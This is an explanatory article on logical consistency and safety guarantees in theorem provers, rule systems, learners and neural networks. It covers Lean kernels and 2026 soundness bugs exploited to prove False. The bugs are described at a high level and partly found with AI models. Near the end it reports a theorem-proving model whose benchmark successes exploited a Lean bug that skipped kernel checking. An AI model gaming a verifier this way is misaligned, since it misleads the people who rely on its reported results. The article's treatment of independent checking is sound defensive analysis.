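# Logical consistency and safety arguments in four kinds of AI system: theorem provers, production rules, inductive learners and neural networks

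## What does it mean for an AI system to be logically consistent?

A set of statements is logically consistent if no one can derive both a statement and its denial from it. Logicians ask whether mathematical theories are consistent, and we can ask the same of any computer program that stores knowledge or answers questions. Some designers can prove that their program will never contradict itself or break a given rule, while others can only test their program and report how often it did either.

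Four kinds cover most of the range of AI systems. A theorem prover derives conclusions from axioms. A production rule system follows if-then rules that people wrote. An inductive learner works out a rule from examples. A neural network adjusts many numbers until its outputs match examples; this kind includes the large language models behind chatbots. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared logic-based methods with machine learning and evolutionary algorithms. Researchers have since compared deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples.

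### The dosing example

Take a program that advises whether to give a drug, D. Its designers want it to follow two rules:

1. Infected patients get drug D.
2. Allergic patients do not get drug D.

Patient A is infected and allergic. A doctor reading the rules would probably treat rule 2 as an exception to rule 1, but the rules as written include no such exception. For each kind of system, we therefore ask what the program will recommend for patient A, and what its designers can promise, before anyone uses it, about its recommendations for everybody else.

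### Statements, entailment and contradiction

A statement is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "patient A is infected". "Give patient A the drug" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. A contradiction is a statement paired with its negation, such as "patient A gets the drug" and "patient A does not get the drug".

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. For example, from "if it is raining, the road is wet" and "the road is not wet", it follows that it is not raining. Platzer (2024) uses this example in *Intersymbolic AI* and observes that the inference is valid whatever "raining" and "wet road" mean. Logic cannot determine whether the road is actually wet, which has to be checked by eye or with a camera.

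A computer can't survey every possible situation, so a prover works with derivations, which are chains of steps that each follow a fixed rule for handling symbols. A proof method is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", has proof methods with both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets one out in full and credits the completeness theorem to Kurt Gödel in 1930. Together, the two properties let us show that a set of statements is consistent by describing one situation in which all of them are true.

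Here are the dosing rules in that logic, where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

- For every patient x: Infected(x) → GetsD(x)
- For every patient x: Allergic(x) → ¬GetsD(x)

These two statements are consistent, because both are true in a ward where nobody is both infected and allergic. They lead to a contradiction once someone enters the record of patient A, who is both, because Infected(A) gives GetsD(A) and Allergic(A) gives ¬GetsD(A). A designer who checked the rules without any patients would have found nothing wrong. Adding a third rule can't remove the contradiction, since in classical logic whatever follows from some premises still follows when there are more of them. The designer has to change or remove an existing premise. The obvious candidate is rule 1, which could become "infected patients who are not allergic get D".

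If nobody repairs it, the contradiction spreads to matters that have nothing to do with patient A. Three lines are enough:

1. Patient A gets D, so it is true that either patient A gets D or patient B needs surgery.
2. Patient A does not get D.
3. So patient B needs surgery.

Line 1 is valid because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Line 2 denies one half, so line 3 concludes the other. The rules and records never mention patient B, and the same three steps could also prove that B does not need surgery. Logicians use the term "explosion" for the fact that any statement can be derived from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different proof, which supposes the opposite of the desired conclusion and then rejects that supposition because the premises already contain a contradiction. A set of statements is therefore consistent exactly when at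 least one statement cannot be derived from it. Because an inconsistent set implies every statement, a derivation from it is no evidence for anything.

This problem occurs in real databases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that computers quite commonly hold inconsistent information, because of typing mistakes or because the data came from several sources, and that no general algorithm can find every such inconsistency. Paraconsistent logics disallow at least one of the steps behind explosion, often the one in line 3, so that a hidden contradiction about patient A does not produce spurious answers about patient B. This restriction also rules out some ordinary reasoning.

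### Four properties that share a name

A system is *internally consistent* if no statement and its negation can both be derived from what it holds. The dosing rules lose this property when patient A arrives. The property makes sense for a system that stores statements and draws conclusions from them. A neural network stores numbers instead, so we can look for contradictions only in its answers.

*Answer consistency* means that a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether cats are mammals, but "no" when asked whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, although the two questions are logically the same. A survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), treats answer consistency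 as a separate problem from getting logic questions right, and classifies failures by the relation between the questions: negation, implication, transitivity (if X came before Y and Y before Z, then X came before Z) and a few more.

Researchers in this area use "consistency" loosely. Gu and Chen count a family of five related questions as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly, which mixes coherence with correctness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes in logical consistency a requirement that each answer follow from an external store of facts, but a model could fail that requirement without contradicting itself.

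*Conformance* means that every output obeys a stated rule for every permitted input. A dosing program conforms to rule 2 if it never recommends D for a patient whose record shows the allergy. A program can conform to rule 2 and still be useless, for example if it never recommends D for anyone.

*Fit* is the agreement of a learned model with its training examples. Machine-learning texts often call this "consistency" too, so a separate word avoids confusion. Platzer describes a network that learns to sort photographs into rainy and dry. If every rainy photograph in the training set was taken at night and every dry one by day, the network can label them all correctly by detecting darkness instead of rain. Testing it on photographs held back from the same collection would not expose the mistake, because they follow the same pattern.

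None of the four amounts to being right. Changing rule 2 to "allergic patients get drug D" removes the contradiction over patient A. A program can then follow both rules without exception, but patient A gets a drug that may kill them. The original two rules are also consistent without the facts about patient A, but together they entail that no infected patient is allergic, which is false because patient A is both.

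Consistent answers can also be wrong. A language model that puts a list of historical events into one definite but wrong order will never contradict itself about which came first. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers methods for repairing contradictions about order in time and space, but reports no effective way of securing both self-consistency and agreement with reality. Repeatable behaviour isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and called an agent consistent on a task if repeated runs produced at most two different sequences of actions. On hard tasks there were 61 such cases, and an approximate text match scored 52 of them as wrong. This measures repeatability rather than logical consistency, and the scoring was rough, but it suggests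 that repeatability shouldn't be mistaken for reliability.

### What each kind of system stores

A theorem prover stores axioms in a formal language, along with rules of inference. It answers a question by searching for a derivation or checking one that a person or another program supplies. In many provers, a small component called the kernel checks every step. People write the axioms, and a reader can look up the meaning of every symbol in them. The derivation also explains the answer. A prover that contains both dosing rules and patient A's record can derive that A gets D, that A doesn't get D, and any other statement.

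A production rule system stores if-then rules and a working memory, which holds the facts of the current case. On each cycle, the program finds the rules whose "if" part matches those facts, picks one by conflict resolution, and carries out its "then" part. This step may add a fact, delete one or issue a recommendation. Designers write the rules, usually with help from subject specialists. Because a "then" part is an instruction, the conflicting rules about patient A do not cause an explosion. The program has one instruction to give D and another to withhold it, and neither implies anything about patient B. What happens to A depends on which rule the program picks and whether it stops there.

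An inductive learner stores a model that an algorithm has selected. The model might be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation. People supply past cases with the right answers attached and decide which models the algorithm may consider, and the algorithm searches for one that fits those cases. To advise on a new patient, the program runs the patient's record through the tree. If no past patient was both infected and allergic, some trees that fit the records perfectly would give A the drug and others would not. Which tree the algorithm selects then depends on the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions by which it prefers one fitting model to another.

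A neural network learns from examples too, but what it stores is much harder to read. Platzer writes the working of one layer as

x⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = f⁽ⁿ⁾(A⁽ⁿ⁾x⁽ⁿ⁾ + b⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here x⁽ⁿ⁾ is the list of numbers that enters layer n, starting with the patient's record in numerical form. The layer multiplies that list by a table of weights A⁽ⁿ⁾, adds a list of offsets b⁽ⁿ⁾ and applies a fixed function f⁽ⁿ⁾. The result enters the next layer. Training computes how the error on the examples would change with each weight and offset, then adjusts all the weights and offsets slightly to reduce the error. Nobody types in rule 1 or rule 2, and no single weight corresponds to either. A large language model is a network of this general kind that produces text a fragment at a time. Its users can include both dosing rules in their instructions, which become part of the input, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that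 the output will follow them.

### Proofs, probabilities and test records

"It will not give D to an allergic patient" can be a claim about all inputs, a claim about a probability or a summary of past tests.

A guarantee for all inputs covers even the worst case. If the dosing program is deterministic and reads just two yes-or-no fields, infected and allergic, there are only four possible records, and running it on all four shows whether the guarantee holds. Richer inputs need a mathematical proof, which formal verification provides. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a research meeting backed by the US National Science Foundation, calls this strong assurance but notes that the methods work poorly on large systems and require assumptions about the environment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety,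 adds that such a proof applies to a model of the world, which always differs somewhat from the world itself.

A probabilistic guarantee puts a bound on how often the system fails, given some assumption about where its inputs come from. Suppose the designers test the program on 3,000 patients drawn at random from the population it will serve, and the program makes no dangerous recommendation. By a standard calculation, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. But suppose that one patient in 10,000 is both infected and allergic, and that the program recommends D for all of them. The bound still holds, and there is about a 74% chance that the sample contained no such patient. The NSF workshop report says more generally that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events, and that they are brittle when the inputs shift away from what the designers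 assumed.

A test record shows what happened in the cases that someone tried. It supports a probabilistic guarantee only if those cases were a random sample of future cases, which hand-picked test patients are not. According to Kim and colleagues, this sort of evidence carries no guarantee that it generalises or covers unusual cases. Testers can improve its coverage, the share of possible situations that some test reaches, by looking for awkward patients such as A, but they would have to think of patient A first.

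Most real guarantees rest on a mixture of kinds of support. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes that engineers list every condition on which a guarantee depends and label each as supported by a proof, data, a decision by someone with the authority to make it, or engineering judgement. For instance, testing a proof checker on examples gives evidence that it is sound but does not prove it. A theorem about the dosing program that relies on this checker has the same weakness.

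### From a rule to a safety case

Any of these guarantees requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the program shall not recommend D for any patient whose record lists an allergy to D". Some requirements are hard to state this precisely. According to the NSF workshop report, formal verification often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, because they typically have no analytical form. An example would be "never gives misleading advice".

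Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is what people need. For NASA, verification supplies objective evidence that the system meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation establishes that the engineers built the right product for the people who will use it. A dosing program could be proved to meet its specification and still fail validation because nurses write allergies in the free-text notes and the program reads only the allergy field.

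A safety case combines this material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence for AI systems into seven categories, including formal methods, test results, expert judgement and records from operation. A safety case applies only to its stated use, so one written for the dosing program on a ward where a pharmacist reviews every recommendation would not cover a ward where the program controls the pump.

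## Can a theorem prover guarantee that it never contradicts itself?

A theorem prover can guarantee that it adds no contradiction to its premises. A sound prover derives only what its premises entail, so it can never derive both a statement and its denial from consistent premises. However, if the premises are inconsistent, it will derive contradictions even when it is working correctly. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes what a prover certifies as "a conditional": the conclusion holds if the hypotheses do. An unconditional guarantee also requires showing that the premises are consistent and that the software is sound. Neither is easy in general, and in 2026 people working with AI models found several ways to make a widely used prover accept false theorems.

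### The dosing rules in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura created it, and mathematicians have built a large shared library for it called Mathlib. In Lean, the clash over patient A looks like this:

```
theorem clash (Patient : Type)
    (Infected Allergic GetsD : Patient → Prop)
    (rule1 : ∀ x, Infected x → GetsD x)
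    (rule2 : ∀ x, Allergic x → ¬ GetsD x)
    (a : Patient) (hi : Infected a) (ha : Allergic a) : False :=
  rule2 a ha (rule1 a hi)
```

The brackets hold the premises: the two rules and a patient `a` whose record shows an infection (`hi`) and an allergy (`ha`). `False` is Lean's name for a contradiction. The proof, on the last line, uses rule 1 to show that `a` gets the drug and rule 2 to show that `a` doesn't.

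Lean is right to accept this theorem, because the premises contradict one another. Lean itself would be at fault if it accepted a proof of `False` that used no premises beyond the few axioms that nearly all of Mathlib relies on. The contradiction does more damage if the designers declare the rules and patient A's record as axioms, since every later theorem can then use it. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a careful reader could still notice that a result about patient B depended on patient A's record.

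The simplest repair is the exception to rule 1 suggested earlier, which in symbols (∧ means "and") is:

- For every patient x: Infected(x) ∧ ¬Allergic(x) → GetsD(x)

The prover now derives that patient A does not get D, and it does not derive the opposite. We can also show that the repaired rules will never contradict each other. Suppose that exactly the infected patients without an allergy get D. Both rules are then true for every possible patient, so no consistent set of infection and allergy records can produce a contradiction with them. The repair also means that the prover must prove a patient is not allergic before it can recommend D. If the allergy field is blank, the prover can derive neither recommendation, and the designers have to decide what the program does then. They will also have to rewrite the rule each time they learn of another exception.

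Designers could instead rank the rules and let rule 2 override rule 1. Classical logic has no ranks, so they would need either a different logic or a translator that turns the ranking into explicit exceptions. Rankings can also conflict. For example, an allergy protocol might put rule 2 first while a sepsis protocol puts rule 1 first. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI with formally verified law, describes the same problem in case law, where a body of precedent is consistent only if no two opposing reasons each outrank the other. Checking this takes a finite search, which suits an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic constraints.

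A solver can also check the premises before the program answers. For patient A, it would find that giving D breaks rule 2 and withholding D breaks rule 1, and report that no answer satisfies both. The program could then call a doctor instead of making a recommendation. The rules stay the same, but the contradiction doesn't spread to patient B. If the designers run the check on all four combinations of infected and allergic before release, they will find the problem without having to think of patient A first.

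### When a program can check its premises

For a single patient, each statement in the dosing example is either true or false. Propositional logic deals with whole statements like these, and a computer can always decide whether a finite set of them is consistent by trying every combination of true and false. Thirty yes-or-no fields give about a billion combinations, and each further field doubles the number. Solvers usually avoid trying most of them, but no method is known to be quick on every set of rules.

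First-order logic adds "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set is consistent. A program that works through all possible derivations will still eventually find a contradiction if there is one, because first-order logic has complete proof methods. If there is none, the search may never end, and someone watching it can't tell whether the set is consistent or has a contradiction the program hasn't found yet.

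Designers can often avoid this problem. Each predicate in the dosing rules describes one patient at a time, and decision methods exist for rules of that kind, even when they mention "every patient". A hospital with a fixed list of patients can also replace "every patient" with a separate copy of the rule for each patient. The problem arises with rules that relate things to each other, such as "x interacts with y", over an open-ended list of things.

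### Gödel's limit and relative consistency

Mathematics needs axioms about infinitely many numbers, which makes its premises difficult to prove consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, also shows that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

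Logicians settle for relative consistency, which means showing that one system is consistent if another is. In the nineteenth century, for example, mathematicians interpreted the "points" and "lines" of a non-Euclidean geometry as points and arcs inside an ordinary disc. All the axioms of the new geometry were true under this interpretation, so any contradiction in the new geometry would also have been a contradiction in Euclid's.

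Mario Carneiro, a computer scientist who has worked on Lean's foundations for years, did something similar for Lean's type theory, the formal system that its kernel implements. In earlier work described in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), he proved it consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with *n* inaccessible cardinals for every finite *n*. An inaccessible cardinal is the size of an infinite set too large to build from smaller sets by ZFC's operations. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist. The proof needs them because Lean's type theory sorts types into an endless series of levels, each containing the one before, and the proof must represent each level with a large enough set.

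*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. So for such statements, trusting Lean's theory amounts to trusting that version of set theory. Most mathematicians do, because people have used set theory heavily for a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that it is consistent but not a proof.

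Carneiro proved his theorem for an earlier version of Lean's theory. Lean 4, an almost complete rewrite, added features that the proof did not cover, including built-in support for nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways of building it, as the whole numbers are built from zero and "one more than". A nested inductive type uses itself inside another type, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Carneiro also found a mistake in a lemma behind a related result, that each expression has essentially one type, and he now treats that result as a conjecture. The consistency proof still holds, because it can be completed without that lemma.

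### How a kernel limits what people have to trust

A proof about a type theory cannot rule out programming mistakes in the software that implements it, and proof assistants are large programs. Their designers therefore put all the checking into one small part, the kernel. In Lean, a proof goes through these steps:

1. Someone states a theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person, an AI model or a tactic proposes a proof. A tactic is a small program that fills in steps, for instance by simplifying an equation.
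3. Lean turns the proposal into a proof term, an expression that spells out every step.
4. The kernel checks the term. In Lean, every proposition is a type and its proofs are the terms of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the theorem.
5. If they match, the kernel adds the theorem to the environment, the store of accepted results that later proofs can use.
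6. Anyone can export the stored terms and check them again with a different program.

Nobody has to trust the second step, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof produced by faulty automation, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. The kernel will also reject an invalid proof from an AI model.

The idea goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and his colleagues described in a book in 1979. Its programming language has a protected data type for theorems, and only the rules of inference can create values of that type. A tactic can run any search, but it can produce a theorem only through those rules. The program also did not need to keep whole proofs, which tended to clog its memory, according to the book's preface, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012). Lawrence Paulson co-wrote Isabelle, a proof assistant in this tradition.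 Lean does keep the proofs, which makes the sixth step possible. The de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, requires a prover to produce proofs that a small, separate program can check.

A kernel can check a proof that no person understands. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 175,187 machine-written files with no accompanying paper. A critic, J. L. Nielsen, pointed out that a condition meant to describe some geometry was just the statement "True", and concluded that the files proved nothing. Schiller (2026) built the archive in 52 hours of computing time and, in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirmed Nielsen's observation but not the conclusion. The final theorem is Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, has no geometric premise, and depends only on Lean's three standard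 axioms. A trivial condition in an intermediate step doesn't weaken the theorem, because "if True, then P" is equivalent to P. Schiller followed the proof through 1,478,219 definitions and theorems without finding the key mathematical argument.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that has to be correct for the guarantee to hold. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper with Lean proofs, lists its own: the Lean kernel, three axioms, and the Mathlib definitions that appear in the theorems. The thousands of other definitions and computer-generated certificates don't belong on the list, because they enter only through proofs that the kernel has checked. The definitions do belong there. If "multiplication" in the library were some other operation, the kernel would happily check theorems about that operation. (A correct theorem can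 also cover too little, which is a separate problem.)

People can recheck a Lean proof in several ways that catch different mistakes. Replaying the proof through the same kernel, starting from an empty environment, catches statements that someone added without having them checked. Running the proof through a separately written kernel protects against mistakes in the first kernel. The best-known alternative kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator guards against a proof of the wrong theorem. The user writes a short file that states the theorem without proving it, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the same statement with no extra axioms, and passes it to a kernel. The number theorists used all three checks.

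People writing proofs sometimes enlarge the trusted base to save time. Lean's `native_decide` command runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result without a kernel check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used it for a search that took about 478,000 processor-hours, because compiled checkers ran between a hundred and a thousand times faster than the kernel. The proof then depended on the Lean compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. The paper shows the danger with a toy example in which Lean accepted a proof of `False`. Lean finds the compiled checker by name and does not confirm that it matches the current definition, and in the example an out-of-date version had been left in place. The paper also gives a second, slower proof that uses only the kernel.

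### Proving that a checker is correct

Since a kernel is a program, people can try to prove that it has no mistakes. In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison set out to verify the kernel of his own prover, which has about 400 lines of code. Gödel's theorem prevented HOL Light from proving its full logic consistent, so Harrison wrote two other proofs. He used HOL Light to prove the consistency of a weaker version without the axiom of infinity, then added a stronger axiom to HOL Light and proved the consistency of the full version. He verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the code itself. Candle (2022), a version of HOL Light by Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell, closed most of that gap with a proof that extends down to the machine code the processor runs.

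MetaRocq, a comparable project for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), verified a checker for the core of Rocq's theory inside Rocq. According to Carneiro, its proof assumes that the checker's computations always terminate, and it takes as an axiom the test that recursive definitions terminate. This test has caused soundness bugs before.

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean in Lean itself, so that people could prove things about it. It can check all of Mathlib, taking 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel. He closely copied the structure of the official C++ code, hoping that a proof about his version would also be evidence about the original, but the two also share mistakes. The proof about Lean4Lean still did not cover inductive types in the summer of 2026, when Lean's best-known failure occurred in that part of the system.

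### Proofs of False in 2026

Carneiro notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, but Lean 4's new features introduced a few. AI models then made it much easier to look for such bugs.

Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, dated July 22, 2026, describe the fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Comparator was immune to the bug, and exploiting it elsewhere required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where such code could already cheat in more direct ways.

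Three days later Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's authors, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean and nanoda both accepted Kumar's proof that this is false.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. To check a nested inductive type, Lean's kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. Anything in the original that the auxiliary type does not use is never checked, so a proof can contain a malformed expression there without being rejected. Nanoda did check those expressions but had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the structure was of the right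 kind. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept where Lean would not check it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, and the proof passed only on the older version of nanoda.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False`, and the Lean team had a fix an hour later. The bug was more serious than Hulin's because it affected even people who used Comparator, according to Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.32.2. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used it to prove that 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking switched on, and Lean listed no axioms for the proof. The advisory, dated August 2, says that no stable release contained the fix, but the notes for 4.32.2 date the fixed release to July 28. Checker developers can now test for the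 fault with Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which contains a malformed declaration that a correct checker must reject.

The Lean team kept looking. Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.33.0, from August 10, describe five soundness fixes, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs also affected users of Comparator, unless they ran an external checker such as nanoda as well. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to `False`, found with the company's internal models. Lean's 2026 release notes for version 4.34.0, from September 14, describe the fixes:

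- **Remembered equalities.** To save time, the kernel kept a record of expressions it had found equal and merged them into groups. Its test for equality never wrongly says yes but sometimes fails to say yes when it should. The kernel might therefore confirm that p equals q and that q equals r, yet be unable to confirm directly that p equals r. With groups, its answer to the last question depended on what it had checked before. A crafted input could exploit this to give an object one behaviour in its type and another in its calculations.
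- **A wrong default.** Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone read data out of them. Otherwise two "equal" proofs could yield the numbers 1 and 2. When the kernel could not work out whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" and skipped this protection.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory, counts how many places use each object. The counter had 32 bits, so after about four billion uses it wrapped around. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the program free an object that it was still using, and turn the corrupted memory into a proof of `False`.

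The overflow was a fault in the trusted base rather than in the kernel's logic, and it wasn't the only such fault. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes feeding random inputs to a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime.

The security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault with the help of GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the fault, which was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove in the ordinary way that the piece was empty, and prove with `native_decide` that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which took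 only a few lines to prove. The kernel worked correctly, because `native_decide` adds the compiled answer as an axiom. That axiom appears in the theorem's list of axioms, so a reader who checked the list would have seen it.

### Would more kernels help?

De Moura concluded from the Collatz affair that independent checking still works. Kumar needed a different bug in each of two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected his proof. In October, Lean 4.35.0 added a command to recheck a proof with several kernels at once.

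This argument is strongest against accidents. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, only one bad proof in a million would get past both. Those odds don't apply to someone deliberately looking for bugs, who can look for a fault in each checker separately and then build one proof that uses both, as Kumar did. A second checker might therefore only double their work. Combining the faults takes skill, but AI models are getting good at it. De Moura began his comment on the episode with "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Brossard).

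The checkers are also not fully independent. Nanoda had the September bug with the wrong default too, though the Lean team believes that Lean4Lean does not have it. Lean4Lean did have the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from the official kernel.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that stored proofs are worthwhile. Writing just after the Collatz affair, he could not think of a case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a prover's kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. He also blames them for large kernels, since the systems that store proofs are the ones that seem to need so much in the kernel. He admits that Isabelle, which doesn't need stored proofs, has also had soundness bugs. His first point has since weakened, because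 the independent checker nanoda caught both of the different exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for the remembered-equalities bug.

Proving a checker correct could do more than adding another unproven one, because it removes a whole class of mistakes. Lean now includes such a checker, con-leche, which De Moura (2026) introduces in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude models from the AI company Anthropic wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a developer at the organisation behind Lean. Like Carneiro's proof, theirs is a relative consistency proof, but it applies to a working program. It shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that the set theory is consistent. Con-leche is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

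The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. The compiler and runtime could also introduce errors that the proof does not cover. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An attacker who wanted to fool both would probably need similar faults in two unrelated compilers or runtimes. This seems a better kind of independence than nanoda's alone, because much less code could contain a bug that the attacker could exploit.

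How much of this a user needs depends on where their proofs come from. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) wrote that defending a proof assistant against deliberate cheating "smacks of paranoia", and he still has a point about people checking their own work. The three September bugs all required specially constructed input, which a hospital's engineers would be very unlikely to write by accident while proving something about their dosing program. Proofs from an AI model need more checking, particularly if its developers trained it by rewarding accepted proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three reported successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese theorem-proving model, exploited a bug in an older version of Lean. The bug let a proof-search command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. A hospital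 that buys machine-written proofs should recheck them with current versions of several kernels, including a verified one. Lean's command for this is `lake check --paranoid`.

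## Do production rule systems stay consistent as rules are added?

Production rule systems do not stay consistent automatically. A new rule can interact with every rule already in the program, and the result may depend on the order in which they fire. Van Soest (1986) warned in *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* that faults become more likely as people add rules, and noted that several people often write the same rule base. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who thought that adding a rule whenever someone finds a case the old rules missed usually produces "a program whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". Designers can avoid much of this trouble by restricting the kinds of rules they write and running a checker after each change.

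### Match, select and act

A production system repeatedly matches its rules against the facts in working memory, selects one of the matching rules by conflict resolution and applies it. *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (Rushby and Crow, 1990) gives the details for CLIPS, a rule language developed at NASA. The condition "infected" matches when that fact is present, and "not forbidden" matches when the fact "forbidden" is absent. If W is the working memory, R the facts the chosen rule removes and A the facts it adds, the new working memory is (W − R) ∪ A. The program stops when no rule matches or when a rule tells it to halt.

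When several rules could fire, CLIPS chooses among them by three criteria. A rule that has just fired can't fire again until its conditions change, which stops the program from repeating one rule forever. Designers can give a rule a number called its salience, and rules with higher salience fire first. Among rules of equal salience, those triggered by newer facts fire first. Ties are still possible, and the CLIPS documentation doesn't specify which rule will then fire.

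Here are the dosing rules as instructions, with a third rule that acts on the other two:

1. If the patient is infected, recommend D.
2. If the patient is allergic, forbid D.
3. If D is recommended and not forbidden, dispense it.

Patient A is infected and allergic, so rules 1 and 2 both match at the start. If rule 2 fires first, the program forbids D and rule 3 can never match. If rule 1 fires first, rules 2 and 3 both match next, so the program may dispense D and then forbid it one step later, when the patient already has it.

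Preferring newer facts makes this worse, because the patient's treatment then depends on the order in which the facts were entered. Suppose a nurse enters patient A's allergy first and the infection second. The infection is newer, so CLIPS fires rule 1, which adds "recommended". That fact is newer still, so rule 3 fires before rule 2 and the program dispenses the drug. If the nurse enters the infection first, rule 2 fires first and patient A is safe.

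None of this can happen in logic, where the same premises entail the same conclusions in any order. In logic, "D is not forbidden" has to be proved, whereas in rule 3 it means only that no rule has forbidden D so far. The program also does not report a conflict when its working memory holds both "dispensed" and "forbidden", unless a designer has specified that the two are incompatible.

Designers could fix the dosing program by giving rule 3 the lowest salience, so that it fires only when no other rule is waiting. This works until a colleague adds a rule with even lower salience that also forbids D.

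### Termination and confluence

A set of rules terminates if the program eventually stops, whatever facts it starts with. It is confluent if the final working memory is the same whatever order the rules fire in. The three dosing rules terminate because they only add facts, and there are only three to add. They aren't confluent, because whether patient A ends up with the drug depends on the firing order.

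No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether it terminates. Rules that can keep creating new facts can simulate any computer program, so such an algorithm would also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. For a similar reason, no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether it is confluent, meaning that the order of firing doesn't affect the outcome. Two rules can be added to a set that simulates a program: "if the program has finished and there is no answer yet, record yes" and "if the program has finished and there is no answer yet, record no". The order of firing then affects the outcome exactly when the program finishes, so a general test for confluence would also decide whether programs finish.

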